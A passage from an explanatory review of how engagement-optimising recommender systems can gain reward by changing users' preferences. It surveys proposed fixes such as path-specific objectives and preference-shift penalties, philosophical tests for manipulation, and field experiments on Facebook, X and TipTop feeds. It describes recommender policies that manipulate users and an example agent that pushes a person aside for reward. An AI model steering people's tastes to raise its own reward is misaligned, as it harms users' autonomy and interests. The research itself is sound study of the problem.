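The fifth premise is that nothing in the reward counts against changing users. But a platform loses all future clicks from someone who quits, so a system with a long horizon is penalised for driving users away. If each provocative item in the worked example drove away 10% of the remaining users, and matched items drove away none, provocation would get 1.02 clicks per original user over two turns, still more than the 1.0 from matched items. Over ten turns it would get about 4.7, compared with 5.0 from matched items, so the longer horizon would protect users. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports something similar from a simulation built on real video logs, where maximising clicks led to low return rates.

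Users can also resist without leaving. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, some users protect their opinions by ignoring recommendations. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop affecting those opinions directly.

But people leave because they are annoyed, and their tastes can change without annoying them. Pinterest penalises images that people open and abandon within about a second, and X lowers posts likely to provoke blocks or reports. Neither penalty applies when a user's tastes have changed and they are happy with what they now want.

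Users leaving can even raise a system's score if that score is a rate. Suppose 80 users click 30% of the time and 20 click 80% of the time. The average rate is 40%. If the 80 leave, the rate doubles, while total clicks per turn fall from 40 to 16. Krueger and colleagues count this as another way for a system to improve its score by changing its users, because it changes which people use the system without changing anyone's mind.

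### Tests on real logs and live products

The Pinterest trials are among the best evidence that optimizing over a longer horizon improves engagement on a live product. They measured sessions, time and return visits but not preferences, so the gains could have come from better matching users' existing tastes, from changing those tastes, or from both.

Matveev and colleagues worked with Yambda-5B, a public dataset of music-listening records. Their system picks a sequence of tracks to maximise the reward for a whole session, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each track earns 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 depending on the share of it the person hears. They estimated that the system would earn more per session than models trained to predict the next track, but they never tested it on listeners. The estimates come partly from a model of user feedback trained on old logs, whose predictions could be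 wrong for unfamiliar sequences. They also did not test whether the extra reward came from changing what listeners like.

If Luo and colleagues are right about the sleep reminders, feedback can raise engagement for weeks without changing users' preferences, so a lasting gain in engagement does not by itself show tampering.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) asks directly whether recommenders gain clicks by understanding people better or by exploiting the limits of their reasoning. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard it is for users to move away from their established tastes, to Amazon book recommendations. It uses Amazon data because most earlier studies had used MovieLens, a non-commercial university site with less pressure to make money from users. A trend in this measure would not show what Amazon's algorithm had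 learned to maximise.

For a direct test, researchers would need to train the same system with and without the link between recommendations and users' later interests, and compare the choices. This follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. Outsiders can rarely run such a test because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary. The paper adds that companies have little incentive to help, since a public demonstration of manipulation could hurt them.

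### Removing the incentive

#### Shortening the horizon

With a horizon of one turn, the app in the worked example goes back to matched items, but it loses the other benefits of a long horizon. For example, a myopic video app opens with a stunt even if the viewer will soon tire of stunts and finish fewer videos overall. Pinterest had a real problem of this kind. Its first penalty for quickly abandoned images improved the overall figures for the home feed, but when the company measured for longer, it found that less active users were engaging and returning less. The engineers then adjusted the penalty for those users.

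Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the part of a system that represents the user's engagement stays myopic, while the parts that represent others, such as creators, plan ahead.

Selection can also bring the incentive back, so Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the models among separate groups of users. When a model changes one group, the next model gets the benefit. This "context swapping" largely worked in the small game but failed in the news simulation. In later experiments, swapping slowed learning at first but eventually made the models more accurate, and more accurate models caused more drift, which may explain the failure.

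#### Cutting the path through the user

Those later experiments come from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which proposes keeping the long horizon but giving the system no credit for reward it earns by changing the user. Engineers first estimate how the user's tastes would develop under some harmless default, such as random recommendations. They then score each choice as if the user's tastes followed that course, whatever the system shows.

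In the worked example, if the user's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, provocative items score 0.3 on each of the ten turns, for a total of 3.0. Matched items total 5.0, so the app shows those. If the user comes to enjoy provocative items for some other reason, the starting point changes and the app can show them. Krueger and colleagues stress that removing an incentive to change preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. Dean and Morgenstern's stationary goal does the latter.

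Farquhar and colleagues show how the path-specific objective can lower an agent's reward, using the example of a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The long path gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person falls in by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

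In a rerun of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But the researchers knew the simulated users' preferences exactly. A real platform would have to model them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that most systems do not try to. They also worry that a model kept separate from the user's behaviour would go out of date, so that someone who took up politics of their own accord might still see very little of it.

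Experiments can't fully solve this problem. To measure the right quantity over several turns, we would have to see how a person responds to a series of provocative items while having the tastes that a series of matched items would have given them. We can't observe this because nobody can be in both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, even unlimited experiments cannot determine the effect without further assumptions.

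The method also removes only the incentive to change users, so a system may still change them unintentionally. In the news simulation, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues, users' interests drifted even when recommendations were random, and drifted faster when the recommender was more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest political beliefs might meet this condition, since people already face pressure from many directions, but they do not test this.

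In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also found that myopic policies can shift preferences in simulation. They propose penalising unwanted shifts directly, which requires a way to tell which shifts are unwanted.

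## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

Penalising every preference shift would make little sense, since every recommender influences its users and some are built to do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of software that picks the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change students' beliefs.

Philosophers often use the word "manipulation" for the wrongful kind of influence. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option. They disagree about how to define manipulation, and four invented cases show why.

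- A film service mixes subtitled films into the suggestions of a man who watches American thrillers. A year later he is looking for Korean films on his own.
- A video feed learns that people who come to like stunt clips finish nearly everything it plays. It shows a woman more and more stunts until almost any clip will please her.
- A video platform quietly lowers the rank of extremist videos for a teenager who has started watching them. He loses interest and never learns why.
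- A student asks a recommender to make her like mathematics, and it succeeds.

Many people would object to the stunt feed and accept the other three. A good test should explain why.

### Five tests

#### Was the influence hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. People can take an influence into account if they can see it, but a hidden one leads them to act for reasons they don't recognise. Susser and colleagues consider this a harm to their autonomy even if they lose nothing else.

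Guilt trips and nagging are the usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be covert, because the target generally knows what is happening. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt others openly have tried to hide the strategy and failed, but this is hard to believe when a teenager nags for a new phone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

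Covertness is a difficult criterion to apply to recommenders because almost all of them could meet it. Few users know how a feed ranks posts, and it is unclear whether covertness requires them to be unaware of the ranking rule, the training process or the system's existence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies chatbots, narrows the definition by also requiring that the system's objective be hidden.

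#### Did it bypass the user's reasoning?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several versions of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. If "bypassing" means leaving reason out altogether, almost nothing counts as manipulation except an imaginary, fully effective subliminal advert. A broader definition that covers any appeal that isn't strictly rational would also include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview.

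Two recent accounts of manipulation avoid the word. Massimo Renzo says manipulators use people's reasoning while interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Michael Klenk says manipulators don't care whether their method reveals any reasons to the target. Klenk's account fits a ranker trained on watch time, which promotes whatever keeps people watching, whether or not it gives them a reason to watch. But the same ranker could just as easily have introduced the man to Korean films.

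#### Did it harm the user?

Richens, Beard and Thompson use a counterfactual test, under which an action harms someone overall if the person would have been better off without it. This test seems too narrow to define manipulation, because tricking people for their own good still appears to wrong them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few, if any, philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does.

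#### Did the system have an incentive or intend the change?

An incentive to change users isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system might never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that an incentive isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent rules out such accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine.

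In the view of the philosopher Marcia Baron, a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do something and to be reckless about the means. This suggests one way to apply the idea of manipulation to an algorithm that tries many designs and keeps the most engaging. The algorithm may have no intentions in the human sense, but its designers can still be reckless about which tactics it finds.

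#### Would the user endorse it?

Platforms could ask people in advance how they would like to change, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta might ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a related standard to chatbots, classifying their replies partly by whether they distort a user's "authentic values".

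People's approval is an imperfect test of whether influence is acceptable. They may approve afterwards only because the influence worked, but if they had to approve beforehand, a recommender could never give them a taste they didn't yet see the point of.

### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Hidden? | Bypasses reasoning? | Harmful? | Intended? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign films | Usually | Mostly not | No | Only if the service rewards new tastes | Probably neutral before, yes after |
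| Stunt feed | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Yes | No before, yes after |
| Extremist videos | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Yes | No before, yes after |
| Maths request | No | Depends on the method | No | Yes | Yes, before and after |

If manipulation were defined by covertness alone, the film service would count as manipulative along with the stunt feed. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, partly to avoid arguing about harm. That definition would include the recommender that did what the student asked, which is a good reason not to adopt it.

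The stunt feed and the extremism case are the hardest to tell apart. Both platforms act secretly and on purpose, and both users would have objected at first but are content later. We distinguish the cases by judging that losing interest in extremism is good for the teenager and that being pleased by almost any stunt clip is bad for the woman. If the teenager's platform had instead buried videos from a lawful opposition party, its secrecy and intent and the teenager's later endorsement could all have been the same. Defining manipulation as hidden, intended and harmful influence therefore gives plausible verdicts here only because someone has already decided what counts as harm.

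### Carroll and colleagues' computable answer

The 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues tries to avoid that decision. They name a few shifts that they consider reasonably safe and measure how far a recommender departs from them, without defining a bad shift. The method has four steps.

1. Train a model on old logs of what users saw and chose. At each turn it estimates the user's current preferences, and training rewards estimates that predict the next choice.
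2. Simulate a new policy before anyone uses it. The policy picks a page, the model predicts what the user chooses, and that choice joins the history for the next turn. Many runs show how preferences would probably move.
3. Choose the "safe shifts" to compare with. One option is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how those preferences would have moved under a recommender that picked items at random.
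4. Penalise the new policy for moving away from them.

For the first step, Carroll and colleagues assume that users are more likely to choose items that match their preferences, according to a known formula. They argue that without some assumption about how preferences turn into choices, it would be impossible to infer preferences from the logs.

To measure distance, they treat preferences and items as arrows, as Dean and Morgenstern do. Let **x**ₜ be the item a user chooses at turn t, **u**ₜ the user's actual preferences and **s**ₜ the safe ones. Then

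distance = Σ E[ **x**ₜ · **u**ₜ − **x**ₜ · **s**ₜ ]

If the user chooses a stunt video at (1, 0), with actual preferences of (0.96, 0.28) and safe preferences of (0.6, 0.8), that turn adds 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36 to the measure. A shift in preferences counts only as far as it changes how much the user values the chosen items, so an item the user would value equally under both sets of preferences adds nothing, however much the two sets differ otherwise.

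Subtracting both distances from engagement and rearranging gives the objective

maximise Σ E[ **x**ₜ · **u**ₜ + ν₁ **x**ₜ · **u**₀ + ν₂ **x**ₜ · **n**ₜ ]

where **u**₀ is the initial preferences, **n**ₜ is the natural ones, and ν₁ and ν₂ set their weights. In effect, three versions of the user score every item: the user as they are, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random recommender.

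The app described earlier could get 0.5 clicks a turn from matched items, or 0.3 on the first turn and 0.8 on each later turn from provocative ones. Suppose the three versions of the user have equal weight and the user's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same. Over ten turns, matched items score 5.0 from each version, for a total of 15. Provocative items score 7.5 from the changed user but only 3.0 from each of the other two, for a total of 13.5, so the app shows matched items.

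But if provocative items earned 0.95 after the first turn, they would earn more over 20 turns, 30.35 to 30. The penalty weakens the incentive to change the user but doesn't remove it, unlike the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, which gives no credit for the change.

### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They placed tastes on a circle, measured in degrees, and started every user near 130°. Users acted most predictably around 80° and 270°, especially 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy easily.

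With a random recommender, tastes spread out and drifted towards 80°. A myopic policy pushed them the other way, and a long-horizon policy pushed them much harder. The researchers then trained both kinds of policy again with the penalty, giving the three versions of the user equal weight. These are the average total scores:

| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
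|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy got the most engagement by recommending items its users would not originally have valued. Adding the penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree, given that LinkedIn reported a gain of about 2% in time spent as an improvement.

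These figures come from policies trained directly on the simulated users and scored using the true rules by which the users' tastes changed. A real platform would have to rely on a model learned from logs. When the researchers used such a model for both training and scoring, the penalised long-horizon policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model gave the unpenalised policy a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. This error is worrying because it makes a harmful policy look better than it is.

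The logs also made natural shifts easier to estimate than they would probably be in practice. On about 40% of turns, the logs recorded users' responses to the same mix of items that the random recommender would show, and few commercial logs are likely to contain so much random exposure.

### Choosing the baseline

The main objection is that picking a baseline is a value judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which Carroll co-wrote a year later, makes this point about his own method. Users might become more polarised without the recommender, and it is hard to see why that should count as safe. It is also unclear whether "without the recommender" means a random feed, one with the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

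In the four cases, measuring from initial tastes would penalise the film service and the maths recommender, although neither user has a complaint. Measuring from a random recommender makes the result depend on which items are available. If few of the platform's videos are extremist, a random feed might also have led the teenager away from them, so the platform's policy would look safe. If the platform were full of extremist videos, the same policy could count as a large departure from the random feed. The selection of items isn't neutral either, because creators make more of what earlier recommenders rewarded.

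Carroll and colleagues anticipated part of this. They don't claim that natural shifts are good, or that the safe shifts they list are the only acceptable ones. They treat a large departure from their baselines as a reason to investigate, and they use two baselines in case either is mistaken. They also point out that giving preference shifts a value of zero, as current systems do, is already a value judgement.

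That last reply is strong because a company can't avoid the choice by ignoring it. The reply about investigating works less well once the distance is part of the training objective, because the policy then learns to avoid departures, including welcome ones, and nobody gets to review them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests varying the baseline with the setting, so that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. It would also cap the total shift a system may cause and the shift at any one step. A cap would catch rapid changes under many baselines, but someone still has to set it, and a cap loose enough for the maths student might also allow the stunt feed.

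### When an AI can influence the standard

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice of baseline would solve the problem. They compare eight objectives for a system whose actions can change how a person evaluates those actions.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system scores each turn by Bob's view at the time, it converts him whenever it counts more than two turns. It leaves him alone if it scores every turn by his initial view. But if Bob starts as a believer, a system using his initial view keeps him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind.

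Serving people's initial preferences can even lead them into lives they would hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Serving his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the system, gives the same result, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

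The paper also finds that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. The stunt feed and the extremism case have the same problem. A formula that uses only how each version of a person scores each action can't always distinguish education from manipulation.

One of the eight objectives, "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy only if every version of the user that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This blocks the stunt feed, because the woman's original self objects. It would permit the maths recommender if no possible version of the student minded. But it also forbids steering the teenager away from extremism, because one version of him wants the videos. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

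Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their rule is often too cautious, but add that if no action passes, designers might ask whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The rule also requires a definition of doing nothing, which is harder to give for a feed, which has to show its posts in some order, than for a chatbot, which can stay silent.

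## What experiments on real feeds have found

Researchers usually compare a platform's normal ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, or with a ranking of their own design. They randomly assign real users to one or the other and, after some weeks or months, measure what people saw, did and thought.

Most of these experiments concern politics. Many measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one, often using a survey "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Political opinions differ from a taste for stunt videos, but these experiments do test on real people whether a feed changes its users.

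Researchers report many of the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 SD moves the middle person in a line of 100 by about one place, and a shift of 0.12 SD by about five.

### The Meta studies of 2020

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users who were moved to a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the normal one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

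On both platforms, the new feeds showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). People also spent much less time on the two platforms and used some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. But their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their feelings about the parties did not measurably change.

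Another of the experiments removed reshared posts from people's feeds. They saw less political news, again with no detectable effect on polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used an experiment with 23,377 participants to test whether echo chambers make people more extreme. For three months, Facebook lowered the rank of content from friends, pages and groups that shared the political leaning of each participant in the treatment group. On a typical day, a participant with the normal feed saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while one in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning than from sources on the other side.

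Seeing fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, and seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Participants' taste for like-minded posts didn't seem to fade either, since those who saw fewer of these posts engaged with a larger share of those they saw.

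The lack of effect has several possible explanations. News and politics each made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed may have only slightly changed the political information a person received. People may also be hard to persuade in the middle of an election campaign. Finally, for ethical reasons, the experiment removed like-minded content instead of adding it, and adding it might have had a larger effect.

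### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The control groups used Facebook's ordinary feed, but Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it at the time, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

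Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed would have had 59 / 0.76 = 78 such posts without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. The right correction is probably smaller, since the experiment began in September and the fall began in November. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

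The academics may not have known enough about the changes to account for them. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The criticism is strongest against the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally shields people from misinformation. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of an effect on attitudes, because both groups in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes presumably affected both. Those changes may still have reduced the amount of inflammatory material that the experiment could remove.

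### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all changed the feeds of people who were already using the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied people who were using a chronological feed. In 2023 X let its users choose between the two feeds, and 24% of the participants had chosen the chronological one before the experiment began.

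The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and surveyed them, then randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed a second survey after an average of seven weeks. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

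The random assignment produced four groups. These are their answers at the end, in per cent:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
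| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The fair comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two, because users were randomly assigned to switch or stay. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed, five or six more people per 100 called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and about seven fewer per 100 had a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching also increased their use of X by 0.14 SD on an engagement index.

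Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index of opinions differed between the groups by 0.017 SD, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. This comparison involved 3,759 people, about three times as many as the comparison for switching it on, so a reversal of 0.12 SD would almost certainly have been detected. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed partisanship or affective polarisation.

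#### Why switching off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and it favours some kinds of account over others. To find out which kinds, the researchers had several hundred participants record the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, while news organisations' share fell from 27% to 11%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose by only one percentage point.

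After switching the algorithm on, people followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not more liberal accounts or news outlets. These follows would still affect what they saw if they switched back to a chronological feed, which consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. Conservative accounts would supply 9 percentage points (60%) more of that feed than for people who had never switched the algorithm on.

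Suppose a woman's chronological feed is 15% conservative. She switches the algorithm on, follows several activists it shows her, and becomes somewhat more conservative as a result. When she later switches it off, her feed is 24% conservative because she still follows the activists. A researcher who recruits her at that point will compare her with similar people who leave the algorithm on. Both groups still see the activists, so their opinions may not differ. If they don't, the researcher would be right to report that switching the algorithm off had no effect, but wrong to conclude that the algorithm never had one.

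The same process could explain the 2020 results, since the Meta experiments also removed the algorithm for people who had been using it. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test Facebook, whose algorithm may favour different content.

The asymmetry may also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default, and react differently to the same posts. It remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

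Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but it doesn't show that the changes in whom they followed made the changes in opinion last. The most direct test would be to switch the algorithm on and then off again, which nobody in the experiment did. The researchers could also see the followed accounts of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed.

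If the explanation is right, it describes much of a preference loop, but the study did not measure how much the newly followed accounts change what the algorithm shows later.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A switch to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only hostile political posts, using a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

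The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feeds during the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished it, 727 were in a trial that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in a trial that inserted extra hostile posts. Each trial had its own control group.

People who saw 91% less hostile content ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and people who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, but it is reassuring that opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

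People reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, on 100-point scales, while using the feed with less hostile content. Adding hostile posts had the opposite effect. These differences were gone by the final survey, so they were probably brief. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change measurably.

A modest increase in hostile content had about as large an effect as its near-total removal. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding polarising material may have a larger effect than removing it, but the estimates are too rough to settle the question. The inserted posts also all came from the participant's own political side, while not all of the posts that were moved down did.

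### Five new rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. Their extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. It gave each person either the normal rankings or one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
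- Another did the same and moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the new rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect is smaller than that comparison may suggest, since a shift of 0.027 SD moves the middle person in a line of 100 by about one place.

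The researchers describe their 1.5-degree result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found in the earlier X experiment, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 degrees measures warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

The evidence for this effect is decent but not overwhelming. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had affected none of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. But three outcomes fell below it, and the estimates for all five rankers were in the direction of less polarisation. The effects were clearest for the ranker that also moved down outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). Neither increased people's knowledge of the news.

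The new rankers only slightly changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. An index of the quality of people's experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. The rankers had no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

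This experiment and the Meta studies disagree less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues reported no measurable effect, but most of their estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, a range that would include this experiment's significant reduction of 0.027 SD. The underlying effects could therefore be almost the same size.

A less hostile feed may also harm its users. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal amount of other content had no such effect. Loneliness rose too, so the researchers think the filter removed some of people's contact with friends and political allies. The study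 was small and needs repeating, especially since Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being when they moved toxic posts down without hiding them.

### Random recommendations in India

All these experiments relied on volunteers. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, avoided this by working with an Indian platform whose terms of service already allowed such tests. The platform, which the study calls TipTop, is similar to TikTok and has about 200 million users. It replaced personalised recommendations with randomly picked posts for 2 million users, chosen at random, and kept the usual algorithm for another 6 million.

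The study focused on "toxic" posts, particularly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Over a month, the random feed reduced views of toxic posts by 27%, but the effect varied widely between users. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content saw about half as much of it as similar people in the control group. Those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because the algorithm had been keeping such posts away from them.

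Time spent on the platform fell by 35%, or about five minutes a day among active Hindi-speaking users. The heaviest viewers of toxic content cut their use the most and reported spending more time on other apps. Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender as one of their baselines for safe preference shifts, and the drop in use suggests how many people might stop watching one.

People in the random group shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they like when the feed stops showing it.

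The sharing data suggest that tastes are slow to fade. They are weaker evidence of where the tastes came from, because this experiment also switched an algorithm off. Years of personalised videos could have produced a taste for toxic posts that a month of random videos might not remove. The survey could also rule out only changes in attitude of about five percentage points or more, and several of the effects on X were about that size.

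### What moved

We can put the findings in a rough order by separating what people saw, what they did, what they thought about current issues, and how they felt about the parties.

| Experiment | Exposure | Behaviour | Opinions | Party loyalty or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More political and untrustworthy content | Much less time | No measurable change | No measurable change |
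| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded content down by a third | Time unchanged | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | More conservative and activist posts | More use, new accounts followed | 0.12 SD more conservative | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | More news, fewer activists | No clear change | No measurable change | No measurable change |
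| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | No measurable change | Not a main outcome | 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | More constructive posts or news | Under 30 seconds a day per platform | Not a main outcome | 0.027 SD |
| Kalra | Toxic posts down 27% | Time down 35% | No measurable change | Not a main outcome |

Exposure changed in every experiment, as the researchers intended, and behaviour often changed too. Opinions about current issues shifted clearly in only one experiment, and none found that a feed changed which party people supported.

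One explanation is that people hold some views more firmly than others. An American may have supported the same party for decades but have no settled view of a new criminal case or a foreign president. The odour experiments showed a similar difference between mild and strong preferences.

The outcomes also depend on what each feed contained. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and their opinions became more conservative. The extensions that reduced hostility or promoted constructive posts made people slightly less hostile to the other party. The newest-first feed on Facebook changed many kinds of content at once, and some of those changes may have had opposing effects. Averaging these results into a single effect of "the algorithm" would therefore be a mistake.

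### Years of use and whole networks

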